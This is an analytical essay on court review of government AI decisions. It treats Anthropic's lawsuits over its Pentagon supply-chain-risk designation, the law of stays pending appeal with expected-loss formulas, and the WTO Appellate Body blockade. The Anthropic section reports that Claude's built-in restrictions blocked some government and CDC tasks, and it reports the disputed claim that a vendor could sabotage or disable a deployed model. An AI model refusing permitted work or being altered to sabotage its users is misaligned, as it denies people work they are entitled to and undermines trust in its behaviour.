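Anthropic's litigation with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the fullest test of judicial deference in a dispute over AI. It concerns military purchasing rather than a ban on a class of systems, but it shows how judges treat an official's claim that an AI product threatens national security.

The Defense Department had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive,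 Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. On March 3 he signed the formal determination, using two statutes. Anthropic challenged his use of both on March 9, and had to do so in different courts. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a company has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may hear the case. The other statute, section 3252 of the military procurement code, has no such clause,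 so Anthropic could go to a trial court in California, where it is based.

### A four-page memorandum

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27. She found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. It warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

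Anthropic answered that once the department has installed a model on its own systems, the company can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department tests it first. The government did not dispute any of this. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn statement on March 17, but a second statement a week later left it out, and the government argued instead that a future version might be sabotaged before delivery. Lin pointed out that many suppliers of defence software could do the same. Anthropic differed only in that officials did not trust it, which the memorandum blamed partly on its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

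The government's lawyers also argued, much as O'Connor had in the nuclear waste case, that predicting supply-chain risk was the department's special expertise and that review should be "most deferential". Lin accepted that the government is owed deference on security. But she held that even "maximum deference" could not help a department with no articulable reason to suspect sabotage. She also found that:

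- the department's own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, not from Michael;
- nothing in the file discussed less intrusive measures, which Congress had told the department to consider;
- Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that "we are very close here" on a contract;
- the government was later discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which was hard to square with fear of a saboteur.

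Lin concluded that the designation was arbitrary, went beyond the statute, punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She annulled it instead of sending it back. But Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Her method was close to Leventhal's. She had to learn how an installed model works, but she didn't have to decide how dangerous Claude is. For background she used a technical statement from Anthropic, which the government also relied on for its account of the testing. Secrecy, one of the main arguments against close review by judges, was not an issue because the government filed its entire record in public.

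Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, but his objection is serious. Still, it is a better reason for the department to buy from another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do, than to label this one a potential saboteur.

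### The D.C. Circuit disagrees

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for it. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

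Lin had treated similar incidents as trivial. Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation was based on a comment by an unnamed executive, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that he did not object to the use.

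Part of the disagreement comes from the statutes. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" one. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, explains how much depended on the word "manipulate". Katsas gave it a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to operate or control skilfully, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the list of verbs with the legislative history and concluded that Congress meant "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that the majority's reading turns any contractor willing and able to enforce terms the department thinks unreasonable into a security risk.

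Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the majority relied too much on a dictionary and too little on what Congress said about the threat. After *Loper Bright*, neither side could ask the judges to defer to Hegseth on what "manipulate" means. But a broad definition has much the same effect as deference, because it leaves the official with very little to prove. Judges could also define "controllable" broadly. If they decide it means only that a developer *can* write restrictions into a system, almost any AI model would qualify.

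The statutes cannot explain why the judges disagreed about free speech, because the constitutional question was the same. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the department kept buying from it, and that Hegseth acted only when the company turned down the contract term. Katsas therefore thought the refusal caused the designation, rather than the advocacy, and he gave little weight to Hegseth's complaints about "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin read the same announcement as an official making an example of a critic. Henderson did not reach the question, since she thought the statute settled the case.

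The two courts also differed on fairness. Katsas thought it was enough that the department notified Anthropic promptly and then let it respond. Lin held that the department should have heard from a domestic company before acting, unless the matter was urgent. She found no urgency, because the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with installed models and because the department decides when to install new ones.

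### What happens to the ruling now

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling lets the government punish American companies for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November, when Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, was last updated. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

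Anthropic has won one case but remains shut out of the department's supply chain until a higher court steps in. When a government bases a restriction on two statutes, the restriction stands unless the courts reject both grounds. An AI regulator could likewise refuse the developer of Class B approval under both the ban and an export law. Sending every challenge to a single court, as suggested earlier, would prevent this if the rule applied whichever power the government used.

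A single court has its own weakness, because the outcome can depend on which judges hear the case. Suppose that six of a court's eleven judges would annul a decision and five would uphold it. A panel of three drawn at random would still uphold it 42 percent of the time. Party may not fully explain the rulings. President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and President Biden appointed Lin, but the first President Bush appointed Henderson to the D.C. Circuit. For a decision as important as ending an AI ban, a statute could require the full court to sit from the start, though this would take longer.

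The case also shows that deference can work against caution, because it helps whichever side the government is on. Katsas's majority wanted "more deference" on assessments of national security, in a dispute where the company wanted limits on the use of AI and the government wanted fewer. If a president ended the ban on Class A to stay ahead of China and called this a security judgement, the charity would face the same deference. Deference protected a precaution in the leaded petrol case, but in *Baltimore Gas* it protected an assumption that waste would never leak.

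Still, Anthropic was better placed than after the June suspension of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. That suspension rested on a law that exempts export controls from ordinary review. The supply-chain statutes required Hegseth to put his determination in writing, so Lin could compare it with the evidence. The International Court of Justice similarly compared Japan's whale catches with the stated aims of its research.

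### Would closer review improve decisions?

The earlier formula for whether to wait for a review left out the chance that judges would wrongly block a sound decision. Closer review probably makes that more likely, as well as making it likelier that they catch a bad one. Let Δ*c* be the rise in the chance of catching a mistaken decision to lift the ban, and Δ*f* the rise in the chance of annulling a correct one. Let *D*ᵣ be the loss while the certifying body makes a correct decision all over again. Closer review has the lower expected loss when

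Δ*c* × *pL* > Δ*f* × (1 − *p*)*D*ᵣ.

Suppose *p* is 1 percent, and closer review catches 5 percentage points more of the mistakes but also annuls 20 percentage points more of the sound decisions. Although that would be poor judging, it would still be worth having if *L* were more than 396 times *D*ᵣ. That ratio is plausible for a class of systems that might kill millions, but not for a faulty chatbot.

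Nobody knows the values of Δ*c* and Δ*f*. To estimate them, a researcher would need decisions, some closely reviewed and some lightly reviewed, that later events proved right or wrong. Most studies measure something easier. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott's *To the Chevron Station* (1990) found that challengers got major changes from the agency in about 40 percent of the cases that courts sent back. Review therefore often changes decisions, but the new decision can be worse than the original.

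The most encouraging evidence comes from English local government. In *Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change* (2010), Lucinda Platt, Maurice Sunkin and Kerman Calvo found that councils facing more judicial review challenges tended to get better official performance scores afterwards. Those scores measure quality independently of the courts. But other pressures could have caused the improvement, and running a housing department has little in common with predicting how an AI system will behave.

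Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein's *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), however, found that Democratic appointees were more likely to strike down conservative agency decisions as arbitrary, and Republican appointees more likely to strike down liberal ones. If closer review gives judges more room to vote according to their politics, Δ*f* could be large.

Anthropic's case is discouraging in a different way, because it shows that finding a mistake does not help much if the official wanted the same result anyway. Within weeks, the litigation exposed a basic technical error in the Pentagon's memorandum, the claim about mid-operation interference, which the government stopped defending in March. The department still reaffirmed the designation in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

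Nobody appears to have tested directly whether judges review decisions better when they examine the evidence closely, though the experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give retired judges the files, with names removed, from old decisions on drugs, pesticides or reactor parts whose results are now known. Half the judges would get the usual instruction to defer, and half would get a scientific aide and a week to study the evidence. The researchers could then count how many bad decisions each group caught and how many good ones it annulled.

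## Whether the ban stays in force during an appeal

Whether the ban stays in force during an appeal may matter more than the final judgment. Judges will need months to review the Class A finding, however closely they examine it, and developers may start training on day 1. If the finding was wrong, someone may finish a system before the court rules and copy it too widely for it to be recalled. A court that keeps the ban in force by mistake delays the benefits of Class A, but it can let developers start on the day it rules.

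### Stays in national and European courts

In the United States, a lawsuit does not normally suspend the decision it challenges. The challenger has to ask for a stay. The Supreme Court explained the test in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), which FindLaw reprints, after a Cameroonian man asked to remain in the country while a court reviewed his case against deportation. Judges consider four factors:

1. whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win;
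2. whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay;
3. whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties;
4. where the public interest lies.

The first two matter most, and a mere possibility is not enough for either. The charity may have a good argument that the certifying body skipped a required step, but it can hardly show that a catastrophe is likely, because even people who fear Class A might put the chance at a few percent. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, points out that the Supreme Court rarely explains its rulings on stays, so the charity's lawyers would also have little guidance from recent cases.

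The history behind *Nken* is more useful to the charity. Until 1996, a deportation case ended once the person left the country, so Congress made the stay automatic for most people. That year it allowed cases to continue after deportation, so a person who won could come back, and it repealed the automatic stay. The same reasoning supports an automatic stay when a government lifts an AI ban, since nobody can bring back a copied model.

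American law also makes it easy to lift a restriction quickly. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires 30 days between a rule's publication and the date it takes effect, but it exempts rules that relieve a restriction. The Congressional Review Act imposes a 60-day wait for economically major rules, but an agency can skip the wait for good cause. The certifying body may also postpone its own decision during a lawsuit, but it is not required to.

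A stay is of little use to the developer of Class B, because suspending a refusal to lift the ban leaves the ban in place. The developer would need an order allowing it to train a forbidden system before the court had decided whether the refusal was lawful, and few judges would grant such an order.

The EU has the same default. Under Article 278 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), a lawsuit does not suspend an EU decision unless the court orders it. To get such an order, the applicant must have an arguable case and show that it faces serious and irreparable damage before the judgment. The judge also weighs the other interests involved. In October 2025 the president of the General Court (2025) rejected a Spanish request about coach and bus services because it was not urgent.

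In two health cases discussed earlier, the precaution stayed in force during the lawsuit. Pfizer asked the court to suspend the ban on its antibiotic, but its request failed in 1999. When France challenged the relaxed rules on sheep and goats, the court's president suspended them in 2007. The Commission then issued a new version, and he suspended that too. The judges upheld the relaxed rules in 2011, so farmers had waited about four years for rules that were lawful.

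### Interim orders between states

The International Court of Justice can order provisional measures to protect the parties' rights until it gives judgment. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), the Court looks for apparent jurisdiction, a plausible right, a link between that right and the measures requested, a risk of irreparable harm, and urgency.

In 2006 Argentina asked the Court to halt construction of the paper mills on the River Uruguay. The judges refused, partly because construction itself threatened no imminent harm and Uruguay bore the risk of having to remove the mills later. That reasoning would be dangerous in a case about Class A, because a state can't recall a model the way it can pull down a mill.

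A state may also disobey an order. In 1973 the Court ordered France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia, but France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. The Court held in 2001 that such orders are binding, but it has no power to enforce them, as *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* notes. It can report disobedience to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

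A recent reform may help a little. Since February 2026, states' reports on how they have carried out provisional measures have been public, according to *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026). If the Court ordered a state to stop training Class A systems and asked for a report, other governments could compare its account with what their own intelligence agencies saw.

The WTO's dispute rules provide no interim relief, so a government defending an AI ban there could keep the ban in force throughout the case. This favours caution, but only by accident, since it protects any other trade barrier too. Welsh (2016) argues in *Frustration through futility* for adding interim relief, mainly to help the poorest countries, which rarely bring cases. A 2013 post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *The Absence of Suspensive Measures in the WTO*, suggests that the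 lack of interim relief is why the Faroe Islands took a fishing dispute with the EU to law of the sea arbitration as well as to the WTO.

### A field trial stopped with a week to spare

Two American lawsuits over engineered organisms show how much an early court order matters. In both, an agency had relaxed its control over an organism that might spread and that nobody could reliably recover.

In 1974 scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments that moved genes between organisms. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, banned the release of organisms altered in this way into the environment. In 1978 it allowed its director to make exceptions. The director thought clearer standards for exceptions might be necessary, but there were still none when he approved a trial by two University of California scientists in June 1983.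 They wanted to spray potatoes, tomatoes and beans with altered bacteria that would protect the plants from frost.

Three environmental groups and two individuals sued. On May 18, 1984, a week before the field trial was due to start, a judge stopped it and barred NIH from approving any other release. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order against the trial in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985). NIH had earlier warned that if a dangerous organism spread, "subsequent cessation of experiments would not stop the diffusion". Yet its review of this trial covered the spread of the bacteria in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal.

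The appeal judges overturned the wider order because NIH might still assess each later experiment properly. A court may also be more willing to stop one Class A project than to restore the ban on the whole class. But if the certifying body lifts the ban on the whole class at once, there may be no individual approvals to suspend. If project licences came first, a court could suspend one licence instead of restoring the whole ban.

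Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but complained that the foundation leading the case had never objected when NIH asked for comments. The scientific advisers had approved the trial by 19 votes to 0, after the applicants cut it from six sites to one. He feared that delaying tactics would cripple a promising science. The trial finally took place in April 1987 and caused no harm. The three-year delay probably mattered little, since frost-proofing bacteria never became an important product, but a similar delay to a successful vaccine would have been much worse.

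### Two years of alfalfa

In June 2005 the US Agriculture Department stopped regulating an alfalfa engineered to survive the weedkiller Roundup, without first preparing a full environmental study. Two seed farms and several environmental groups sued about eight months later. They didn't ask for an interim order, and more than 3,000 farmers planted an estimated 220,000 acres before the judge ruled, according to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010).

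The judge found in 2007 that the department had broken the law. He annulled its decision and prohibited almost all new planting nationwide until it finished the study. The department had proposed letting planting continue under six restrictions, including minimum distances from ordinary alfalfa and rules on cleaning equipment.

The Supreme Court set aside the nationwide prohibition by seven votes to one. It held that the judge should not have ruled out a limited release before the department had designed one, and that the farms had not shown that every such release would do them irreparable harm. But the annulment stood, so almost nobody could grow or sell the alfalfa until the department made a new decision, as Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Decision in Monsanto case* (2010) explained. The charity would therefore do better to challenge the decision that lifted the ban, because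 suspending or annulling that decision makes Class A illegal again for every developer, including those not in the lawsuit.

The Court also rejected the assumption that a missing environmental study is normally enough to justify an injunction. That weakens the frost bacteria ruling, which had treated the inadequate assessment as an irreparable injury in itself.

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, doubted that the department could enforce its restrictions and thought contamination would last, according to passages quoted in WIMS's *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). Later fieldwork partly supports him. For *Occurrence of Transgenic Feral Alfalfa* (2015), Greene, Kesoju and colleagues searched roadsides in three western counties in 2011 and 2012. They found stray alfalfa at 404 of 4,580 sites, and 27 percent of the 404 had plants with the engineered gene.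 Nearly all the plants had taken root before the department deregulated the crop again in February 2011.

The annulment did not remove the stray alfalfa, and it let farmers keep the fields they had already planted. The harm appears modest. *“Born to Run”?*, a review of engineered plants growing without human help, found that crop genes had moved into truly wild populations in only a minority of cases. Copies of an AI system might be as hard to collect as stray alfalfa and much more harmful.

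### When is a suspension worth its cost?

The earlier formula for waiting also gives a rule about months. As before, *p* is the chance of error and *c* the chance that the review catches it, but *L* now counts only the harm that would be beyond repair by the time of the ruling. Let *d* be the cost of delay per month and *m* the number of months. A court should suspend the decision when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *d* × *m*.

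Strictly, the right-hand side should count only the cases in which the class is safe, but this hardly matters when *p* is small. Suppose *p* is 2 percent, *c* is 25 percent, *L* is $1 trillion, *d* is $500 million a month and the review takes seven months. Suspension is then worthwhile, because it prevents an expected $5 billion of harm and costs $3.5 billion. In the table, the inputs shown vary and the others stay at these values.

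| Change | Expected harm prevented | Cost of delay | Suspend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | $3.5 billion | Yes |
| Chance of error is 1 percent | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion | No |
| Review catches one error in ten | $2 billion | $3.5 billion | No |
| Review takes a year | $5 billion | $6 billion | No |
| Delay costs $2 billion a month | $5 billion | $14 billion | No |
| Harm is $100 trillion | $500 billion | $3.5 billion | Yes |
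| Harm is $100 trillion, chance of error is 0.1 percent | $25 billion | $3.5 billion | Yes |

In the first case, fairly small changes reverse the answer, but almost none do once the possible harm approaches a year of the world's economic output. People who expect a serious but limited accident can therefore argue about the length of the review, while people who fear extinction will always want a suspension.

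*L* is easy to overstate. If developers need a year to train a Class A system and the judges will rule in seven months, annulment alone may prevent most of the harm. But if a developer can adapt an existing model in a week, almost all the harm could become irreversible before the ruling.

The formula also gives a different answer from *Nken*. In the first case, the suspension is worth having even though it prevents a disaster only one time in 200. An American judge would ask whether the charity is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in a concurring opinion that a strong showing on one of these cannot excuse a failure to show the other. A judge could therefore refuse the charity a stay because disaster is improbable, even if the charity had a 60 percent chance of proving a legal error. If Congress wants judges to weigh small chances of very large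 harm, it has to write that test into the ban.

If *L* is large enough, the formula would justify a suspension for almost any lawsuit, however weak. It would also suggest that the certifying body should never have lifted the ban, which is the question the review is meant to answer. A fixed time limit guards against this better than asking a judge to assign a value to human extinction.

### Evidence that goes out of date

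Anthropic's challenge to its designation as a supply-chain risk shows roughly how long an expedited case takes in the United States. The D.C. Circuit refused in April 2026 to suspend the designation but agreed to expedite the case. Its panel ruled on September 25, which was 206 days after Defense Secretary Hegseth signed the determination on March 3.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the time horizon of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. At that rate, 206 days, or about 6.8 months, is enough for growth of

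2^(6.8/3.6) ≈ 3.7 times.

If the best models could manage 27-hour tasks on the day of the decision, their successors could manage 100-hour tasks by the day of the ruling. By November 20, when Morse wrote about the pending request for a rehearing, 262 days had passed since the decision, enough for task length to grow roughly fivefold.

METR's figure comes mostly from software tasks, and a system's danger doesn't rise in proportion to its time horizon. An AI ban might also slow the trend. Still, the legal definition of Class A doesn't limit how capable a system may be. Judges who look only at the file from day 0 could uphold the finding based on tests of models that nobody uses any more.

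Old evidence can also hurt the developer of Class B. The developer may have already fixed the fault that led to the refusal while the court is still considering the version that failed.

### Should a lawsuit suspend the decision automatically?

If an appeal automatically suspended a decision to lift the ban, judges would not have to guess within a few days how a technical case will turn out. In German administrative law, a neighbour's formal objection to a permit usually suspends it, though the permit holder can ask the authority or a court to let work begin. But Germany has removed the automatic suspension for many projects that politicians want built quickly, including most onshore wind turbines. An automatic suspension in an AI ban would face the same pressure if a government thought it was falling behind in AI.

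The main objection to an automatic rule is that it invites abuse. Competitors would have even more reason to file hopeless lawsuits, and an honest objector could keep suing. The foundation that stopped the frost bacteria trial soon sued again over a private company's field-test permit in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1986), and later sued NIH again in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (summarized by Quimbee). Under an automatic rule, each filing could have stopped work before a judge had read it. At the figures above, five consecutive seven-month cases would cost $17.5 billion in delay.

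A statute could prevent most of this by allowing only one suspension for each decision to lift the ban, along with using the single court suggested earlier and setting a 30-day filing period during which training could not start. The suspension would expire after a further 60 days unless the judges gave reasons for extending it. Making losing challengers pay for the delay would discourage abuse more directly, but it would also deter any charity that couldn't cover a developer's losses from bringing a challenge.

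A short deadline will make judges miss some errors, but it can still be the better choice. Suppose a two-month review catches 15 percent of the mistakes and a seven-month review catches 25 percent. With the other starting figures unchanged, the short review prevents $3 billion of expected harm and its delay costs $1 billion, for a gain of $2 billion. The long review gains $1.5 billion. These percentages are invented. Courts can work fast, though. On December 18, 2024, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the TikTok case, and it ruled on January 17, two days before the ban took effect.

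Lifting the ban in stages would reduce the benefits lost during the suspension. In the alfalfa case, the Supreme Court left room for a limited release with precautions, and Bergeson & Campbell's *Supreme Court Sets Aside Injunction* (2010) notes that objectors could challenge such a partial step separately. The certifying body could first let a few licensed developers train Class A systems on monitored computers, with no copying or sales, and allow wider use only after the review. Researchers would get some of the benefits early, and inspectors could still shut the systems down. Stevens's doubt also applies here, because the restrictions are only as effective as the inspections. If the danger is that a system escapes during training, even the first stage should wait until after the review.

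Judges also need newer evidence than the day 0 file. The ban could require the certifying body to send the court fresh test results every month and give each side one chance to respond. If the new results undermined the finding, the court could send the finding back to the body at once. The body shouldn't be able to use these updates to replace bad reasons with better ones while the ban stays lifted.

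The body that issued a decision should also not be able to escape a suspension by issuing the decision again. The Congressional Research Service notes that some American appeals courts are more willing to dismiss a case when the party that has stopped the disputed conduct is a government agency rather than a private party. An AI ban could provide that a suspension also applies to any replacement decision until a judge has examined what changed. Objectors would then not have to apply for a suspension a second time, as France did.

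## How the WTO's appeal body was blocked

A rule that suspends a decision until the appeal is over works only if the appeal is eventually resolved. At the WTO, appeals stopped being resolved in December 2019, when the Appellate Body became too small to hear them. The United States caused this alone, without leaving the organisation or changing its rules, by refusing month after month to agree to new judges.

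### Vetoes over rulings and over judges

A government that thinks another has broken a trade agreement must first try to settle the dispute through talks. If the talks fail, it asks the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all 166 WTO members sit, to set up a panel. The accused government can block the first request but not the second. The United States objected to Brazil's first request, in a case about American duties, on November 24, 2026, according to the WTO, and Brazil can get its panel by asking again.

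The panel hears both sides and writes a report, which has no legal force until the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. Adoption follows negative consensus, under which a step goes ahead unless every member objects. The winner would have to object to its own victory to block a report, so adoption is almost automatic. Before 1995, under the older GATT system, adoption required positive consensus, under which a step goes ahead only if no member objects, so the loser could veto the ruling against it. In *Is there a Future for the WTO Appellate Body*, Van den Bossche (2022), a former chair of the Appellate Body, calls the GATT system "dysfunctional" and its replacement one of the main achievements of the talks that created the WTO.

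Governments giving up their veto wanted some protection against panels that got the law wrong, and the Appellate Body provided it. Either party can appeal on a point of law before the members adopt the panel's report. Three of the Appellate Body's seven judges then hear the case and have at most 90 days to rule. The Dispute Settlement Body can't adopt the panel's report until they rule, and it adopts their ruling by negative consensus too.

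The judges serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. Each appointment or reappointment requires positive consensus, so any of the 166 governments can block it. The negotiators left this veto in place when they removed each government's veto over rulings.

If the seven terms were evenly spaced and no judge served a second, a seat would become vacant about every seven months. The fifth vacancy, which leaves too few judges to hear a case, would come about 27 months after the first, but in practice it took 29.

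### From seven judges to none

The United States first objected to individual judges. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to back a second term for Jennifer Hillman, the American member of the Appellate Body. It later opposed a Kenyan candidate, James Gathii. In May 2016 it blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea and said openly that it disagreed with rulings he had joined. The other six judges warned in a letter that tying reappointment to particular rulings could damage trust in their independence.

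In 2017 the Trump administration began blocking every appointment to the WTO's appeal body. Three seats fell vacant that year. In February 2018 the WTO's director-general urged Washington in an interview to avert "paralysis" (AFP, *WTO chief urges US to avoid paralysing trade system*, 2018). A fourth judge left that September. Two more terms ended on December 10, 2019, leaving one judge, Hong Zhao of China, whose term ended on November 30, 2020. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

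The other members have protested at almost every meeting since. In November 2019, 117 of them proposed to start choosing new judges, according to SVIR/SSDI's *117 WTO Members reiterate joint call to launch selection process*. On June 23, 2026, the United States rejected the same proposal, by then from 130 members, for the 98th time, as Kanth (2026) reported in *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*. At the latest meeting, on November 24, Colombia presented it for 132 members, and the United States rejected it for the 102nd time. Under positive consensus, one member can block the proposal even if the other 165 support it.

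Some trade lawyers argued that the members could vote on appointments, because the WTO's founding agreement allows majority votes when consensus fails. But the rules on disputes require consensus, and a vote might have driven the United States out of the WTO. The members never tried one. Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026) suggests another reason. The members disagree about most of what needs reforming but broadly agree on preserving decisions by consensus. Even governments that resent the American veto want to keep consensus because it gives them a veto too.

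### The American complaints

The United States has substantial complaints about the Appellate Body, and some governments that want it back share them. Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists five, which appear below with the usual replies.

| American complaint | Reply |
|---|---|
| Appeals overran the 90-day limit | Governments appealed more points in longer cases but created no extra seats |
| Judges finished cases after their terms had ended | A working rule from 1996 allowed this, and governments went along with it for two decades |
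| The judges gave opinions on points they didn't need to decide | The treaty told them to address every issue the parties raised |
| They reviewed the meaning of countries' domestic laws | They couldn't tell whether a law broke the rules without working out what it meant |
| They treated their past rulings as binding | Panels could depart from a ruling for "cogent reasons", and exporters want similar cases to end the same way |

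Overreach is a more serious charge than missed deadlines and overrunning terms, which are easy to fix. The best-known example comes from the rules on dumping, which means selling abroad for less than at home. Suppose a foreign firm sells one machine in America for $10 less than at home and another for $10 more. On average it isn't dumping, but American officials used to count the second sale as zero instead of letting it offset the first. This gave a dumping margin of $5 a machine and grounds for a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this method, although the United States maintained that it had never agreed to give it up. Under the treaty on dumping, judges also had to accept a national authority's reading of the rules if the text permitted it. Robert Howse, who does not defend the American blockade, concedes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* (2023) that the Appellate Body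 ignored this provision.

The United States also argues that WTO judges' rulings are too hard to correct. If Congress thinks the Supreme Court has misread a statute, it can pass a new one. WTO members can in theory override an interpretation with a three-quarters majority, but they have never done so, and they hardly ever amend their agreements. An interpretation by three judges in Geneva is therefore close to permanent. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) presents this as a matter of sovereignty, since the United States could become subject to "rules that the U.S. Congress has not approved". *Eight years on, US continues to paralyse dispute settlement system* (Kanth, 2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, described a rigid system "built by unaccountable bureaucrats in Geneva" at Davos in January.

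At the October 2026 meeting the United States identified 56 examples of overreach from 2000 to 2019. Even if it is right about all 56, it has chosen an odd remedy. The treaty requires members to fill vacancies as they arise, which is Colombia's main argument, and it makes no exception for a member that dislikes past rulings. The blockade also took the appeal away from governments that had no part in the mistakes, and it hasn't freed the United States from the case law. Howse read the panel reports issued since the Appellate Body stopped working and found that panels still follow its rulings, with only small variations.

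The other members tried to meet the complaints. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that answered them almost point by point. It restated the 90-day limit, restricted judges' work after their terms ended and declared that past rulings were not binding. The United States rejected it that December and asked why the judges had felt free to ignore the rules. The question was fair, since restating a rule does little if the judges were already disregarding it, but it left the other governments with nothing specific to offer.

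In June 2022 ministers promised a fully working dispute system by 2024. Trade β Blog records that the United States circulated a paper in July 2023 that contained no proposals, that the Guatemalan diplomat leading the talks lost his post in February 2024, and that the deadline passed without agreement. In January 2026 even the European Union wrote in a footnote to its reform paper that these talks should resume "when the conditions are right". A new round began in June under Brazil's ambassador and has so far consisted largely of information sessions. At one of them, on October 27, members discussed making panel reports final. The United States warned the chair that day against summarising members' views from the informal meetings, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026).

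American officials now say that members must first reflect on whether a reformed system is possible. A government that can veto appointments never has to say what would satisfy it, because it already gets what it wants while members disagree.

### Appeals into the void

Because the appeal body has no judges, a losing government can block a panel ruling indefinitely by appealing it. WTO members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and the rules don't cover cases where nobody can hear the appeal. This tactic is legal, and trade lawyers call it an appeal into the void. WTO remedies apply only to the future and begin only after the appeal, so the winner can't retaliate in the meantime and gets no compensation for the years of delay.

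Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, counted how often governments used this option. Panels issued 25 reports from 2020 to 2022. In three of the disputes, a standing agreement bound both sides to take any appeal to arbitration. In the other 22, either side could appeal into the void, and 18 of the reports were appealed this way, eight by the United States and three by India. The accused government filed 17 of the 18 appeals, as one would expect, because a government that loses before the panel can appeal to stop the ruling from taking effect, while a complainant that loses gains nothing by appealing to a body that can't reverse the result.

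By April 2025, 32 panel rulings were stuck this way, according to the encyclopedia article *Appellate Body*, and governments have added at least two since. One is a ruling on EU steel duties, which the European Union and Indonesia both appealed in November 2025. The United States appealed another.

On January 30, 2026, in a case brought by China, a panel ruled against tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022. The law pays clean energy projects a bonus for using American-made components. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) reports that the panel found breaches of three agreements, on trade in goods, investment measures and subsidies. At the meeting on February 24, the United States refused for the 95th time to let members choose judges for the appeal body, then appealed to that body, which has no judges to hear the case (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to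 Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The United States said the panel had missed an opportunity to deal with China's efforts to dominate these industries.

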